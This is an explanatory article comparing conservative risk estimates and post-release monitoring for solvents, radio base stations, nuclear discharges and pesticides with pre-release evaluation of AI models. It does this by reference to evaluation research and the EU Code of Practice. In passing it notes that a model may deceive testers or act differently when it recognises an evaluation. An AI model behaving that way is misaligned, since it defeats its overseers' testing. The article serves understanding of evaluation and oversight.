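# Conservative risk estimates before release and how monitoring after release checks them

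## Estimating high before release and measuring afterwards

A conservative risk estimate is deliberately set high, so that the true value should lie below it. Regulators use such estimates to decide whether to approve products that are not yet in use, such as a new solvent or radio transmitter, because nobody can measure the public's exposure to them yet. Once an approved product is in use, somebody measures the real exposure to check whether the estimate was high enough. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted parts of this procedure to decide whether they can release a new model, and the European Union has put much of it into a code of practice for the most advanced models.

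In outline the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a quantity to limit, such as the amount of a solvent that a person inhales in a day.
2. Set the limit, meaning the level that the regulator has decided people should not exceed.
3. Calculate a conservative estimate of the quantity, or upper bound.
4. Approve the product if the estimate lies below the limit. The distance between the two is the margin.
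5. Measure the realised value, meaning the exposure that occurs once the product is in use, and compare it with the estimate.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Exposure Assessment* (1992) defines conservative assumptions as those that tend to maximise the estimate. For example, an assessor who assumes that a person stays at home 24 hours a day must report the resulting contact time as an upper limit, not as a best estimate. An assessor who sets every variable to its limit at once (highest concentration, highest intake, lowest body weight) produces a "theoretical upper bounding estimate", which should exceed the exposure of everyone in the population.

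### An invented case

Suppose that a new floor varnish gives off a solvent vapour, and that the regulator has set a limit of 12 milligrams (mg) a day on what the most exposed resident inhales. The daily intake is the concentration in the air, times the volume of air that the resident breathes per hour, times the hours at home. The assessor takes the highest concentration from the test rooms, 0.4 mg per cubic metre, a high breathing rate of 1 cubic metre per hour, and 24 hours at home:

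0.4 × 1 × 24 = 9.6 mg per day

That is 2.4 mg under the limit of 12 mg, and the regulator approves the varnish. A point forecast, by contrast, is a best guess of the true value, as likely to be too low as too high. For the same resident, a colleague making a point forecast might use 0.25 mg per cubic metre, 0.8 cubic metres per hour and 18 hours, which gives 3.6 mg.

A year later inspectors find that the most exposed resident in their survey inhales 4.8 mg a day. The point forecast was a quarter too low. The conservative estimate of 9.6 mg still holds. It is twice the measured figure, but that gap is not an error, because the assessor never claimed that the value would be near 9.6 mg. Had the inspectors found 10.5 mg, the conservative estimate would have been wrong. The varnish would still be within its limit, but the regulator could no longer trust the same calculation for the next varnish.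 A sound reading above the estimate refutes it, but lower readings are consistent with it without proving it, because the inspectors may have missed the flat with the sealed windows.

How strongly a high reading counts against an estimate depends on what the assessor claimed. The 9.6 mg figure is an upper bound for every resident. EPA also uses a weaker figure, the high-end estimate, which lies above the 90th percentile of the population but no higher than its most exposed member. If an assessor puts the 95th percentile at 6 mg, one resident in twenty should exceed 6 mg, so a single reading of 7 mg would not be surprising.

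### Why regulators accept a high estimate

A conservative estimate takes little work. EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) describes a first tier, the screening-level analysis, in which assessors take default values at or beyond the high end of the expected range, calculate an exposure and compare it with a threshold from toxicology. Usually they apply more laborious methods only to exposures above that threshold. They may then vary the inputs one at a time to find out which affects the result most, or run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws the inputs at random from their distributions thousands of times and produces a distribution of exposures. EPA reasons that more certain data are usually worth paying for only if they would change the decision. The regulator would approve the varnish at either 3 mg or 9 mg, so a study to find out which is right would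 waste money.

A high estimate also needs less data. Laboratories cannot reliably measure a chemical below a certain concentration, so an assessor who wants an accurate average has to estimate the missing readings carefully. An assessor who is only screening can give each missing reading the highest value it could have had, and can stop there if the result is still harmless. Monitoring data for pesticides in surface water and groundwater usually do not cover all the conditions and places in which people might use a product, according to EPA's *Evaluation and Use of Water Monitoring Data in Pesticide Aquatic Exposure Assessments*, so the agency combines the data with models and screens out the low-risk products first.

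An estimate that is too high leads to needless precautions, while one that is too low can leave people exposed to something harmful. But estimates do not automatically err on the high side. EPA says its theoretical upper bound holds only if the assessor knows the limits of the parameters. A calculation can also omit a route of exposure, as in EPA's example of an estimate of inhaled contaminants that ignores vapour from hot water in the shower. Cautious values for the other inputs would make up for such an omission only by luck.

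Cautious estimates can quickly become far too high because their inputs multiply. Three inputs that are each double the true value give a result eight times too high, and EPA warned in 1992 that stacking conservative assumptions can produce unrealistic bounds. If the limit had been 8 mg instead of 12, the varnish would have failed with an estimate of 9.6 mg, although the inspectors' most exposed resident inhaled only 4.8 mg. That failure would not have shown that the varnish was dangerous. A bounding estimate can show that a route of exposure is insignificant, but showing that one is significant takes more information and an estimate within the range of real exposures. The manufacturer would then have to pay for another study, reformulate the varnish, or wait, while people kept using the old varnish, which might be worse.

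Excessive caution also makes later measurements less informative, because the higher the estimate, the less anybody learns from finding the actual value below it. Almost any measurement would fall below an estimate of 96 mg, even if the assessor had badly misunderstood how vapour builds up in a closed room.

### What a measurement can test

A measurement can test the estimate, the assumptions behind the estimate, or the limit, and success on one is weak evidence about the others.

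The inspectors need only the total to test the estimate, 4.8 mg against 9.6, but it has to be the right kind of total. In *What is An Exposure Assessment?*, EPA prefers measured data to modelled estimates if the data are representative, which is a demanding condition. EPA illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical set of 100 rooms. The concentration of a pollutant is zero in 50 of them and rises in steps from 1 to 50 units in the rest. With one person in each room, a snapshot finds 50 people unexposed and one person exposed to 50 units. If people move between the rooms at random, everyone's long-run average is 12.75 units. A regulator who had correctly estimated that the long-run average would not exceed 20 could therefore think the snapshot disproved the estimate. If the estimate had instead been that momentary exposure would never exceed 20, the average would wrongly appear to support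 it.

To test the assumptions, the inspectors have to measure each input separately. Suppose they find 0.6 mg per cubic metre in the air of the most exposed resident's flat, 50% above the assumed maximum. This resident breathed 0.8 cubic metres an hour and was at home for only 10 hours a day, so the total inhaled was 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 mg. The total was low because the resident spent so little time at home, and inspectors who recorded only that figure would have reported a success and missed the error in the assumed air concentration. A housebound person in the same flat, breathing 1 cubic metre an hour, would inhale 0.6 × 1 × 24 = 14.4 mg, which is above both the estimate and the limit.

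Checking whether 12 mg a day is safe requires looking for illness among the people exposed, which neither of these measurements does. If residents who inhale 4.8 mg fall ill from it, the limit was too high, even though the assessor's estimate was sound and the regulator applied the limit correctly. Under EPA's approach, assessors must settle the level of concern with the managers who make the decision, and sometimes with the affected community. EPA also advises a separate assessment for unusually susceptible people, but concedes that the data are seldom good enough to identify them.

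### The same steps for an AI model

With AI, the product is a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small, connected processing units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, images or sound, then refine it, often by rewarding the outputs they want. They then build a system by combining the model with other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful content. For example, GPT-5 is a model used in the system ChatGPT. An agent is a system in which the model can plan and use tools, such as a web browser, with much less human supervision.

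*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that because a model's weights come from fitting to data, developers have no blueprint from which to work out what it will do. They can't calculate its behavior the way they could calculate how much of a substance someone inhales, by multiplying a concentration by a breathing rate, so they have to run the model to find out.

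Before release, developers run tests called evaluations, which can measure a model's capabilities or its propensities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) drew this distinction for dangers on the largest scale. A capability is something a model can do when someone gets the best out of it, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's network. A propensity is how often a model does something of its own accord in ordinary use. Developers can try to put an upper bound on a capability. Because a propensity is a rate, they can forecast it before release and measure it afterwards.

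In practice, capability and propensity are easy to confuse. A model that does not deceive its tester in a difficult setting may be honest, or it may lack the skill to deceive. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists this confusion among the faults of existing propensity tests. Another is that testers often ask a model what it would do in an imaginary situation instead of placing it in a realistic one.

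Touzet and colleagues follow an international safety standard in defining risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and they trace the events that must occur for a model to harm someone. One of their examples begins with the release of a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes, which trick people into giving up passwords or access. Whether harm follows depends on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The result may be a minor disruption or a widespread power failure. Capability scores are inputs to this kind of calculation, and Touzet and colleagues object that most published risk estimates for AI go no further than these scores.

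Stopping there can be defended by the logic of the bounding estimate. Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. This sets the later links of the chain to bad values, much as the varnish assessor assumed that the resident stayed at home for 24 hours. If the model lacks the capability, the rest of the chain hardly matters. But this argument depends on correctly finding that the capability is absent, and it gives no estimate of the harm to expect from a model that has it.

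Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most risk-management standards for AI predate general-purpose models and address narrower systems. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, is newer. Its part for the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes all five steps in some form. Developers who sign the Code define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The developers estimate the probability and severity of harm, add a safety margin, and release the model only if they find the risk acceptable. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out the model's best performance,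 safeguards that people get around, and the accuracy of similar past assessments.

Under the Code, the final comparison is less exact than it is for a varnish, for two reasons. First, developers may express the estimate as a range of probabilities and sums of money or as a single word such as "moderate", and they cannot tell whether a count of incidents is higher than "moderate". Second, the main purpose of the monitoring is to learn whether the risk is still acceptable, which means comparing it with the limit, not the estimate. Only the clause about past accuracy gives developers a reason to check whether the estimate was right.

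Deployment means putting a model into use, either by the public or inside the company that made it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders know especially little about use inside the companies. Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of the system or its effects after deployment, and can include user feedback, incident reports, logs that protect users' privacy, and searches of public forums for patterns of use. Shevlane and colleagues give two reasons to keep testing after deployment: users find applications and ways of prompting that no tester anticipated, and developers keep changing the model, for instance by training it further on data from its use. An updated model is partly a new product, so the risk estimate for the old one may not cover it. Shevlane and colleagues expect safe deployment to be gradual, with the developer widening access as evidence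 of safety accumulates and using measurements from one stage to help decide on the next.

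## Radio transmitters and radioactive discharges

Mobile-phone base stations and nuclear sites both expose nearby residents to emissions that physicists can calculate in advance and inspectors can measure later. Base stations emit radio waves, which warm body tissue if they are strong enough. Nuclear sites release small amounts of radioactive material into the air and the sea under permits. Both go through all five steps, although at nuclear sites much of the final measurement step is calculation.

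### The distance around an antenna

The quantity to limit near a base station is the power density S, meaning the radio power that passes through each square metre. Maggi, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Actual EIRP Control for EMF Compliance with Minimum Traffic Guarantees*, give the formula for free space:

S = EIRP / (4πr²)

Here r is the distance from the antenna, and 4πr² is the surface area of a sphere with that radius. EIRP (equivalent isotropic radiated power) is the transmitted power times the antenna's gain. The gain is how many times stronger the signal is in one direction than it would be from an antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The formula applies in the far field, where the waves spread out as if from a single point.

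Suppose that a rooftop station transmits 200 watts (W) through an antenna with a gain of 250 in its strongest direction. Its EIRP is 200 × 250 = 50,000 W. If the limit for the public is 10 W per square metre, the power density falls to the limit at

r = √(50,000 / (4π × 10)) ≈ 20 metres

The operator then has to keep the public out of the space within 20 metres of the front of the antenna. A balcony 15 metres away would receive 17.7 W per square metre, so the operator could not put the station on a site with a balcony that close.

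The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Determination of RF field strength, power density and SAR* (IEC 62232, 2025) is the international standard for such assessments. It covers three stages. Before a station goes on sale, an assessor works out the boundary around it. Before a particular station starts operating, an assessor adds up the exposure from it and from other nearby sources in the places people can reach. Once it is running, surveyors measure the field on site. The standard sets no exposure limits, so assessors take them from the rules that apply where the station stands, many of which follow the guidelines of the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection.

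The 20-metre figure is conservative about the station because it assumes continuous transmission at full power, with the strongest beam pointed straight at the person. The formula also assumes empty space, which is not conservative, because walls or metal barriers can reflect additional waves towards the balcony.

### From theoretical to actual maximum power

Assuming constant full power in one direction is much less accurate for newer antennas than for older ones. Many 5G stations have arrays of small antennas that form narrow beams and steer them towards individual phones. These beams have a very high gain, and therefore a long exclusion distance, but a beam points at any one balcony for only part of the time. Rybakowski, in a doctoral thesis on such antennas, argues that assessments at maximum power significantly overestimate exclusion distances. In a city, the overestimate can rule out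 a roof that would have been acceptable.

The IEC's "actual maximum approach" replaces the theoretical maximum with a high value of the power that the station sends in a given direction, averaged over several minutes. *EMF mitigation of mobile networks* (Grangeat, 2022), a presentation by the engineer who leads Nokia's work on these exposures, takes the key figures from a simulation of a 64-element array in *A Statistical Approach for RF Exposure Compliance Boundary Assessment in Massive MIMO* (Baracca et al., 2018). In the simulation's cautious configuration, a single phone always had data waiting and moved to a new place only once a minute, so the beam stayed in one direction for longer than it would have with many moving users. Even so, 95% of the six-minute averages were at or below 26% of the maximum power, and 99% were at or below 33%.

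Because power density falls with the square of the distance, a quarter of the power halves the distance. The percentages that Grangeat reports give the following results for the 50,000 W station:

| Power assumed in the beam's direction | EIRP | Exclusion distance |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical maximum | 50,000 W | 20 m |
| 99th percentile of six-minute averages (33%) | 16,500 W | 11.5 m |
| 95th percentile of six-minute averages (26%) | 13,000 W | 10.2 m |
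| 95th percentile of 30-minute averages (18%) | 9,000 W | 8.5 m |

The last row is lower because a busy spell has less effect on a longer average. Newer exposure guidelines average exposure over 30 minutes instead of six, so changing the averaging time alone would move the boundary 1.7 metres closer to the antenna.

With a factor of 0.25, the exclusion distance is about 10 metres and the balcony at 15 metres receives 4.4 W per square metre instead of 17.7, so it now passes easily. But the approval now rests on a weaker claim. The station could not exceed the theoretical maximum without a change to its equipment, but it should exceed the 95th percentile in one six-minute period in twenty, and more often if people nearby use their phones in ways the simulation did not include.

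The operator therefore has to monitor the transmitted power or cap it. Grangeat distinguishes the two by where the operator sets the threshold. Monitoring is enough if the threshold is above the highest average power the station has recorded, and counters inside the equipment can confirm that the average stays below it. If some recorded averages exceed the threshold, the station's software must limit the power. An operator can also cap the power in only one segment of the area around the station, such as the directions that face a nearby building.

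The cap applies to an average over a sliding window, so the station can exceed it briefly. With a threshold of 12,500 W and a window of six one-minute periods, the total for the window may reach 6 × 12,500 = 75,000 W. If the station sends 50,000 W towards the balcony in the first minute, it has 25,000 W left for the next five. Maggi and colleagues add a guaranteed minimum for each period, so that calls do not drop when the allowance runs out. If that minimum is 15% of the threshold, or 1,875 W, the station must reserve 4 × 1,875 = 7,500 W for the last four minutes and may send at most 17,500 W in the second minute.

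If a station always uses all the power it is allowed, heavy traffic will exhaust its allowance and force it down to the guaranteed minimum. Keeping the station at or below 12,500 W in every period avoids this, but restricts users even when the network is nearly idle. Maggi and colleagues propose a compromise that starts to reduce power as recent use builds up. They also offer a quicker way to calculate the remaining allowance, which treats any past period below the guaranteed minimum as if it had been at the minimum. This can only overstate past use, so the station may transmit less than it could have, but never more than the cap allows. Earlier studies they cite found that a threshold at a quarter of the maximum hardly affects users.

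Averaging also does not address short, strong exposures. At 10 metres, the full beam delivers 40 W per square metre while it points at someone, although the average over the window is 10 W per square metre. An annex to the standard covers limits for brief exposure and includes the power reduction factors at which meeting the average limit guarantees that the brief limits are met too.

### Measuring around a working station

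A cap changes what later measurements can test. If the estimate uses the theoretical maximum, it is so high that a low reading on the balcony provides little information. If it uses the actual maximum without a cap, readings over several weeks would test whether the simulated traffic resembled the real traffic. Once the software enforces the threshold, the average stays below it regardless of traffic, so measurements mainly test whether the software works.

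Grangeat reports a test at a 5G antenna. Engineers placed a phone so that the station's beam pointed past a field probe, then compared the probe's readings with values derived from the station's counters. The two rose and fell together as the load changed. With the cap set at a half and then a quarter of the maximum, neither the counters nor the probe exceeded the threshold. In a second test, with two phones in different segments, the cap held in the segment where it applied and did not affect the other.

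However, the readings matched the values from the counters only to within 4 decibels, a factor of 2.5. Grangeat attributes the difference to reflections. With an error of that size, if the counters implied 10 W per square metre at a boundary, the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 25. The counters are therefore good evidence of how much power the station transmits, but weaker evidence of how much reaches a particular balcony, which someone has to measure there with a probe. The test also comes from a manufacturer that benefits from shorter exclusion distances. The standard's case studies include work by operators and regulators as well, so the method depends less on manufacturers' claims.

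Surveyors who take a reading on the balcony may do so when the station is sending very little. A reading of 0.1 W per square metre on a quiet morning would not show how high exposure gets when everyone nearby streams a football match. Surveyors can instead measure a reference signal, which the station sends at a steady power regardless of traffic, and scale it up to full load. If the station steers its beams, the scaling must allow for the difference between the broad beams that carry the reference signal and the narrower ones that carry data. In one antenna that Grangeat describes, the data beam is nominally 4.1 decibels stronger, so ignoring the difference would give a full-load figure 2.6 times too low.

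A direct reading therefore shows the exposure at that moment, while a scaled reading estimates the exposure the station could produce. Surveys that use direct readings can find levels far below the limit without testing the worst case. The scaled figure comes closer to the conservative estimate, but it depends on antenna properties that the surveyors assumed rather than measured.

### The dose from radioactive discharges

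Limits around a nuclear site apply to the dose, which is the radiation a person receives, weighted by how much harm it can do. Dose is measured in sieverts, and doses near nuclear sites are usually small fractions of a millisievert (mSv) a year. The UK limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year. In England, according to *Radioactivity in food and the environment (2023-24)* (Williams and Dean, 2025), the Environment Agency assesses the discharges before it issues a permit, then checks that the site complies and monitors the surroundings independently.

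The assessment before the permit follows the material from the pipe or chimney to the person. Assessors start with the amount the site will discharge, calculate how it disperses, and estimate how much ends up in fish, milk or beach sediment. For food, the last step is a multiplication:

dose = concentration in the food × amount eaten × dose coefficient

Each radioactive substance has its own dose coefficient, which converts an intake of radioactivity into a dose. Radioactivity is measured in becquerels (Bq), or atomic decays per second. Suppose each kilogram of lobster contains 5 Bq of a substance with a coefficient of 0.001 mSv per becquerel. Somebody who eats 20 kilograms in a year receives 5 × 20 × 0.001 = 0.1 mSv. A cautious assessor assumes that the site discharges everything its permit allows, and that the person lives close by and eats a lot of local food.

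The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends calculating doses for a "representative person", whose dose is representative of the more highly exposed people in the population. The *RIFE 30 Technical Summary, Radioactivity in Food and the Environment, 2024*, from the UK's environmental regulators and food safety agencies, explains how they apply this idea after discharges have begun. Surveyors ask people near a site what they eat and where they spend their time. The agencies use the answers to construct profiles, such as someone who eats a lot of shellfish or spends many hours on the mudflats. They calculate a dose for each profile, and the one with the highest dose becomes the representative person.

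This person is hypothetical, but the combination of habits comes from the survey, which keeps the assessor from imagining a resident who eats the most lobster, drinks the most milk and never leaves the beach. The result resembles EPA's high-end estimate more than its theoretical upper bound. A real resident with a larger appetite for lobster than anyone in the survey could receive more. Habits also change, so the surveyors have to return. In 2024 they visited Hartlepool, Hinkley Point, Sellafield, Hunterston and the Dumfries and Galloway coast. The next year's survey for Sellafield, Cefas' *Radiological Habits Surveys*, sets what local adults ate in 2025 beside the previous year's results. (Cefas is the UK government's marine science centre.)

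Laboratories and field teams made about 10,000 analyses and dose-rate measurements for the 2024 report. The dose to the representative person was below the limit at every site, and at most of them it was below 2% of the limit. The three highest figures were:

| Location | Dose in 2024 | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Capenhurst | 0.22 mSv | Radiation directly from the site |
| Cumbrian coast near Sellafield | 0.20 mSv | Past discharges from a phosphate plant |
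| Grove Centre, Amersham | 0.087 mSv | Radiation directly from the site |

The representative person in Cumbria ate a lot of crustaceans. Of that person's dose of 0.20 mSv, 0.18 mSv came from naturally occurring radioactive substances, chiefly polonium-210, that a former phosphate works near Whitehaven had discharged into the sea. Another 0.018 mSv came from Sellafield and a nearby waste repository, through their permitted discharges and some direct radiation from the repository. A regulator who compared the total with a forecast for Sellafield's discharges could therefore blame Sellafield for a dose that came mostly from another source.

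The split is uncertain because seawater naturally contains polonium-210. The agencies subtract the middle of the expected natural range from the measured concentration. If lobsters contain 15 Bq per kilogram and the natural level is assumed to be 10, the excess is 5. If the natural level at that spot is actually 12, the excess is 3, and the dose attributed to the phosphate works falls by 40%, even though the measurement was correct. In 2024 the concentrations in crustaceans were within or close to the natural range, so the 0.18 mSv depends heavily on this subtraction.

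Sellafield Ltd's *Environmental Performance Review 2025-26* (2026) uses much the same data as the regulators but puts the marine dose from the company's own operations, past and present, at 0.049 mSv for 2024 and 0.044 mSv for 2025. The 2024 figure is 2.7 times the regulators' 0.018 mSv. The company explains that the regulators' assessment covers all sources, while its own covers only the Sellafield site. The regulators' representative person is whoever receives the highest total dose, in this case someone who eats a lot of lobster. When only Sellafield is counted, the most exposed person is someone who spends long hours on the beach, where sediment holds material from the site. This beach exposure accounted for 0.034 of the company's 0.049 mSv. Both figures can be right because they cover different sources and different people. A forecast of the dose from Sellafield alone should be compared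 with the company's kind of figure.

The agencies estimate the dose "after the fact" to people in Cumbria from measured concentrations, surveyed habits and standard coefficients, without using personal dosimeters. Where no monitoring data exist, they model the reported discharges instead. Measured concentrations test the assumptions about discharge and dispersion, and the surveys test the assumptions about diet. But if the assessors used the same dose coefficient before and after release, an error in it would affect both figures equally, so comparing them could not reveal the error.

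Averages over food and sediment also miss isolated radioactive particles and objects. In 2024 the operator's monitoring teams found and removed 51 of these from Cumbrian beaches. The health authorities consider the risk to beach users very low, but they had to assess it separately, by estimating the chance of encountering a particle and the dose that would result.

### Best estimates with stated uncertainty

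Engineers who design nuclear reactors face a harder version of the same problem, because they must predict the effects of an accident that they hope never to observe. For a loss of cooling water, they must show that the metal casing of the fuel would not get too hot. The traditional method combines conservative assumptions in a single calculation. US rules, for example, required engineers to assume 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the standard of the day gave. Since 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also accepted a realistic calculation if engineers state its uncertainty.

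To estimate risk conservatively, engineers run a Monte Carlo simulation of an accident and use a high percentile of the results. They commonly run it 59 times and take the highest result. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so engineers can be 95% confident that the highest result lies above it. They don't need to assume any particular shape for the distribution of results.

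The arguments for stacking conservative assumptions are largely practical. A regulator can check each assumption separately, nobody has to agree on the probability of an unusual pump failure, and the extra margin may absorb some errors that no one thought of. But excessive margins cost money, and the calculation describes an accident that would not happen. It can mislead engineers who want to know which safety system matters most or what operators would see on their instruments. An assumption that is conservative for temperature may even be optimistic for pressure.

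A best estimate with a stated range is more useful for those purposes, and measurements can test it more strictly. If engineers predict 700 to 900 °C in an experiment and measure 500 °C, they learn that their model is wrong. The same measurement would not have contradicted an upper bound of 1,200 °C. But the range covers only the uncertainties that the engineers included. If the model omits a physical process, all 59 runs omit it too, and the narrow range makes the answer look more reliable than it is.

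Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates of the remaining risks. For antennas that steer their beams, the base-station standard likewise describes both a deterministic conservative approach, which uses the theoretical maximum, and a statistical one, which uses the 95th percentile.

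Uncertainty matters in the measurement as well as in the estimate. An annex to the IEC standard simulates 10,000 trials with a surveyor and an auditor. If the field is exactly at the limit, each is equally likely to read too high or too low, and both use their best estimates, the surveyor will pass a station that the auditor fails in a quarter of cases. In another version, the surveyor uses the upper end of a 95% confidence interval and the auditor uses the lower end. The surveyor then passes the station only if it is clearly under the limit, the auditor objects only if it is clearly over, and contradictions become very rare. However, the surveyor will also reject some stations that comply.

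### Why these checks are strong

Both checks start from a quantity with a standard unit. Inspectors in Lyon and Leeds mean the same thing by 4 W per square metre, and neither has to decide whether an event was serious enough to count. The quantity still has to be defined carefully, as the two doses for Sellafield show, but once the parties agree on whose dose to count and which sources to include, any remaining disagreement is about numbers.

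The instruments' errors are also largely known. The base-station standard lists them, from probe calibration to temperature response, and gives a method for combining them. When a concentration of radioactivity is too low to measure reliably, laboratories report it as "less than" a stated value, so that readers can tell a clean sample from an insensitive test.

Organisations other than the operators can monitor nuclear sites. The UK programme is independent of the sites' operators and serves as a check on their own monitoring, according to the Environment Agency's *Radioactivity in food and the environment (RIFE) report* (2018). In Switzerland, the nuclear regulator runs 57 probes around the power plants and publishes their readings online in real time, so anyone can check them, though the dose itself still has to be calculated. ENSI's *Radiation Protection Report 2025* puts the potential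 dose to the public from the country's nuclear installations below 0.01 mSv for the year, against a limit of 1 mSv.

Inspectors usually know where to look, because the locations of base stations and discharge pipes are known. They can tune a receiver to one station's frequency, or identify a radioactive substance by its radiation. Polonium-210 is harder to trace because it has both natural and industrial sources. Agencies also check places where they expect no contamination. The UK programme samples food and seawater far from any nuclear site, and instruments at ports screen imports for contamination from unknown sources. Instruments at Dover detected caesium-137 in a consignment of food, and a laboratory measured 396 Bq per kilogram in a sample of dried blueberry powder. The Food Standards Agency saw no safety reason to keep it off the market, but the check had found contamination that no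 forecast for a British nuclear site would have included.

Finally, the thing being measured does not change its behaviour in response to measurement. A lobster takes up the same amount of polonium whether or not it will be tested, whereas an AI model may act differently when it recognises an evaluation. Radio fields are almost, but not entirely, unaffected by measurement. A surveyor's body reflects waves and disturbs the reading, so the IEC standard estimates this effect and includes it in the uncertainty. A phone in the surveyor's pocket could have a larger effect, since a 5G station may steer a beam towards it. The engineers in Grangeat's test deliberately used that response to bring the beam to the probe.

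## When later measurements contradicted the estimate

Conservative risk estimates can still be too low. Insecticide concentrations in streams have exceeded the predictions of European regulators' models more often than the models' developers said they would, and the batteries of the Boeing 787 failed hundreds of times more often than its makers had calculated. In a related case, regulators approve new medicines after trials that cannot rule out rare side effects, and about a third of these medicines later turn out to have a safety problem serious enough for an official warning.

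### Pesticides in streams

Before the European Union approves a pesticide, assessors use a set of models called FOCUS to predict its concentration in the water beside treated fields. The predicted concentration has to stay below a limit. Assessors set this limit by taking the lowest relevant concentration that affected aquatic organisms in tests and dividing it by a safety factor of up to 100 (Stehle, 2015, *A Meta- and Risk-Analysis of Global Insecticide Contamination of Agricultural Surface Waters*).

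Suppose a farmer sprays 100 grams of an insecticide per hectare, which is 10 milligrams per square metre, and 3% of it drifts into a ditch. Each square metre of the ditch receives 0.3 milligrams. If the water is 30 centimetres deep, there are 300 litres under each square metre, so the concentration is 1 microgram per litre. If the most sensitive species reacts at 50 micrograms per litre and the safety factor is 100, the limit is 0.5 micrograms per litre, so the insecticide fails.

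Assessors can then try a more detailed calculation. FOCUS has four steps, each meant to be more realistic and less cautious than the one before. Steps 1 and 2 use a ditch of still water like the one in the example. Step 3 simulates spray drift, runoff and drainage into a pond, ditch or stream in ten "realistic worst-case" scenarios, each with its own soil, slope and weather. Step 4 adds protective measures, such as an unsprayed strip along the water. A strip that cut the drift from 3% to 1% would lower the concentration in the example to 0.33, and the insecticide would pass.

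The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) explains that the ten scenarios date from 1996 to 2001 and were meant to represent the main farming areas of the 15 member states of the time. A substance needs a safe use in an area that corresponds to at least one scenario. The FOCUS working group claimed that the highest prediction from the ten would be at or above the 90th percentile of real exposures, so no more than about one measurement in ten should exceed it.

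In *Regulatory FOCUS Surface Water Models Fail to Predict Insecticide Concentrations in the Field* (2012), Knäbel, Stehle and colleagues tested this claim against 122 insecticide concentrations, 77 in water and 45 in sediment, from 22 field studies. Other researchers had taken the samples between 1995 and 2007 in France, Germany, Italy, the United States, South Africa and Argentina. When several crops or scenarios could apply to a site, Knäbel and colleagues used the highest prediction, which favoured the models.

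| Calculation | Water samples above the prediction | Sediment samples above the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4% | 0% |
| Step 2 | 14% | 13% |
| Step 3 | 23% | 42% |
| Step 4 | 31% | 49% |
| Step 3 with data from the actual site | 43% | 78% |

Of the 29 approved insecticides whose assessments Knäbel and colleagues could check, 24 depended on the steps with the worst results, 20 on step 4 and four on step 3.

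Most of the predictions were too high. At step 3, the typical prediction for water was more than ten times the measured concentration. But the predictions were no higher at sites with high concentrations than at sites with low ones, so assessors could not use them to identify the worse situations.

For the last row of the table, Knäbel and colleagues replaced the standard inputs with the application rates, weather and field sizes reported in the original studies. The model's estimates were then too low more often, even though better data should make a sound model more accurate. The pessimistic standard inputs had apparently been offsetting errors elsewhere in the calculation.

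Knäbel and colleagues suggest some sources of those errors. The models convert daily runoff to hourly runoff by assuming a peak rate of 2 millimetres an hour, so 16 millimetres of runoff takes eight hours to reach the stream. In a violent storm, most of it could arrive much faster and cause a short, high peak. The models also can't simulate runoff and drainage entering the same water at the same time.

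Farmers who ignored the rules could explain some of the high readings, but probably not most of them. The step 3 calculation does not include unsprayed strips, so it already covers farmers who spray up to the water's edge. Knäbel and colleagues therefore attribute at most 8 percentage points, the difference between steps 3 and 4, to missing strips. They concede that some farmers may also have sprayed more than the permitted amount.

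### The dispute over the comparison

Manufacturers dispute that these measurements tested the models. *The European regulatory system for plant protection products* (Schriever, Jene and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of BASF, Syngenta, Bayer and a German industry association, cites a review that accepted only three of the 22 studies as comparable. The rest came from outside the EU or from places where insecticide could also have reached the water from farmyard drains, irrigation, roads or pest control in buildings, whereas FOCUS covers only what leaves a correctly sprayed field.

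The same difficulty arose with the Cumbrian lobsters, where a total from several sources could not test a forecast for one source. It considerably weakens the case against the models. The three accepted studies contain 17 measurements of two insecticides, too few to settle whether the predictions hold nine times out of ten. But the difficulty is a weaker defence of the approvals, because an insect in the stream is exposed to insecticide from every source.

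Schriever and colleagues also point out that a 90th percentile allows for some exceedances, but Knäbel and colleagues found more than it allows. In their European studies, eight of 24 water samples exceeded the step 3 prediction. If the true share were 10%, the chance of eight or more exceedances in 24 samples would be about 1 in 600. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because samples from the same study resemble each other and researchers often took them just after rain, when concentrations peak.

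Whether the predictions passed depends on what the 90% refers to. Schriever and colleagues take it to mean 90% of all situations "in space and time", including quiet days. They conclude that the predictions passed in a survey of 124 German stream sites, because fewer than 6% of samples exceeded them, although the highest measurement did so for 13 of 16 pesticides. Stehle argues that insecticides reach streams in rare, brief peaks and that these peaks do the harm, so even many samples from quiet days are little help in judging the danger. If the predictions are supposed to cover the peaks, they failed for 13 of the 16 pesticides.

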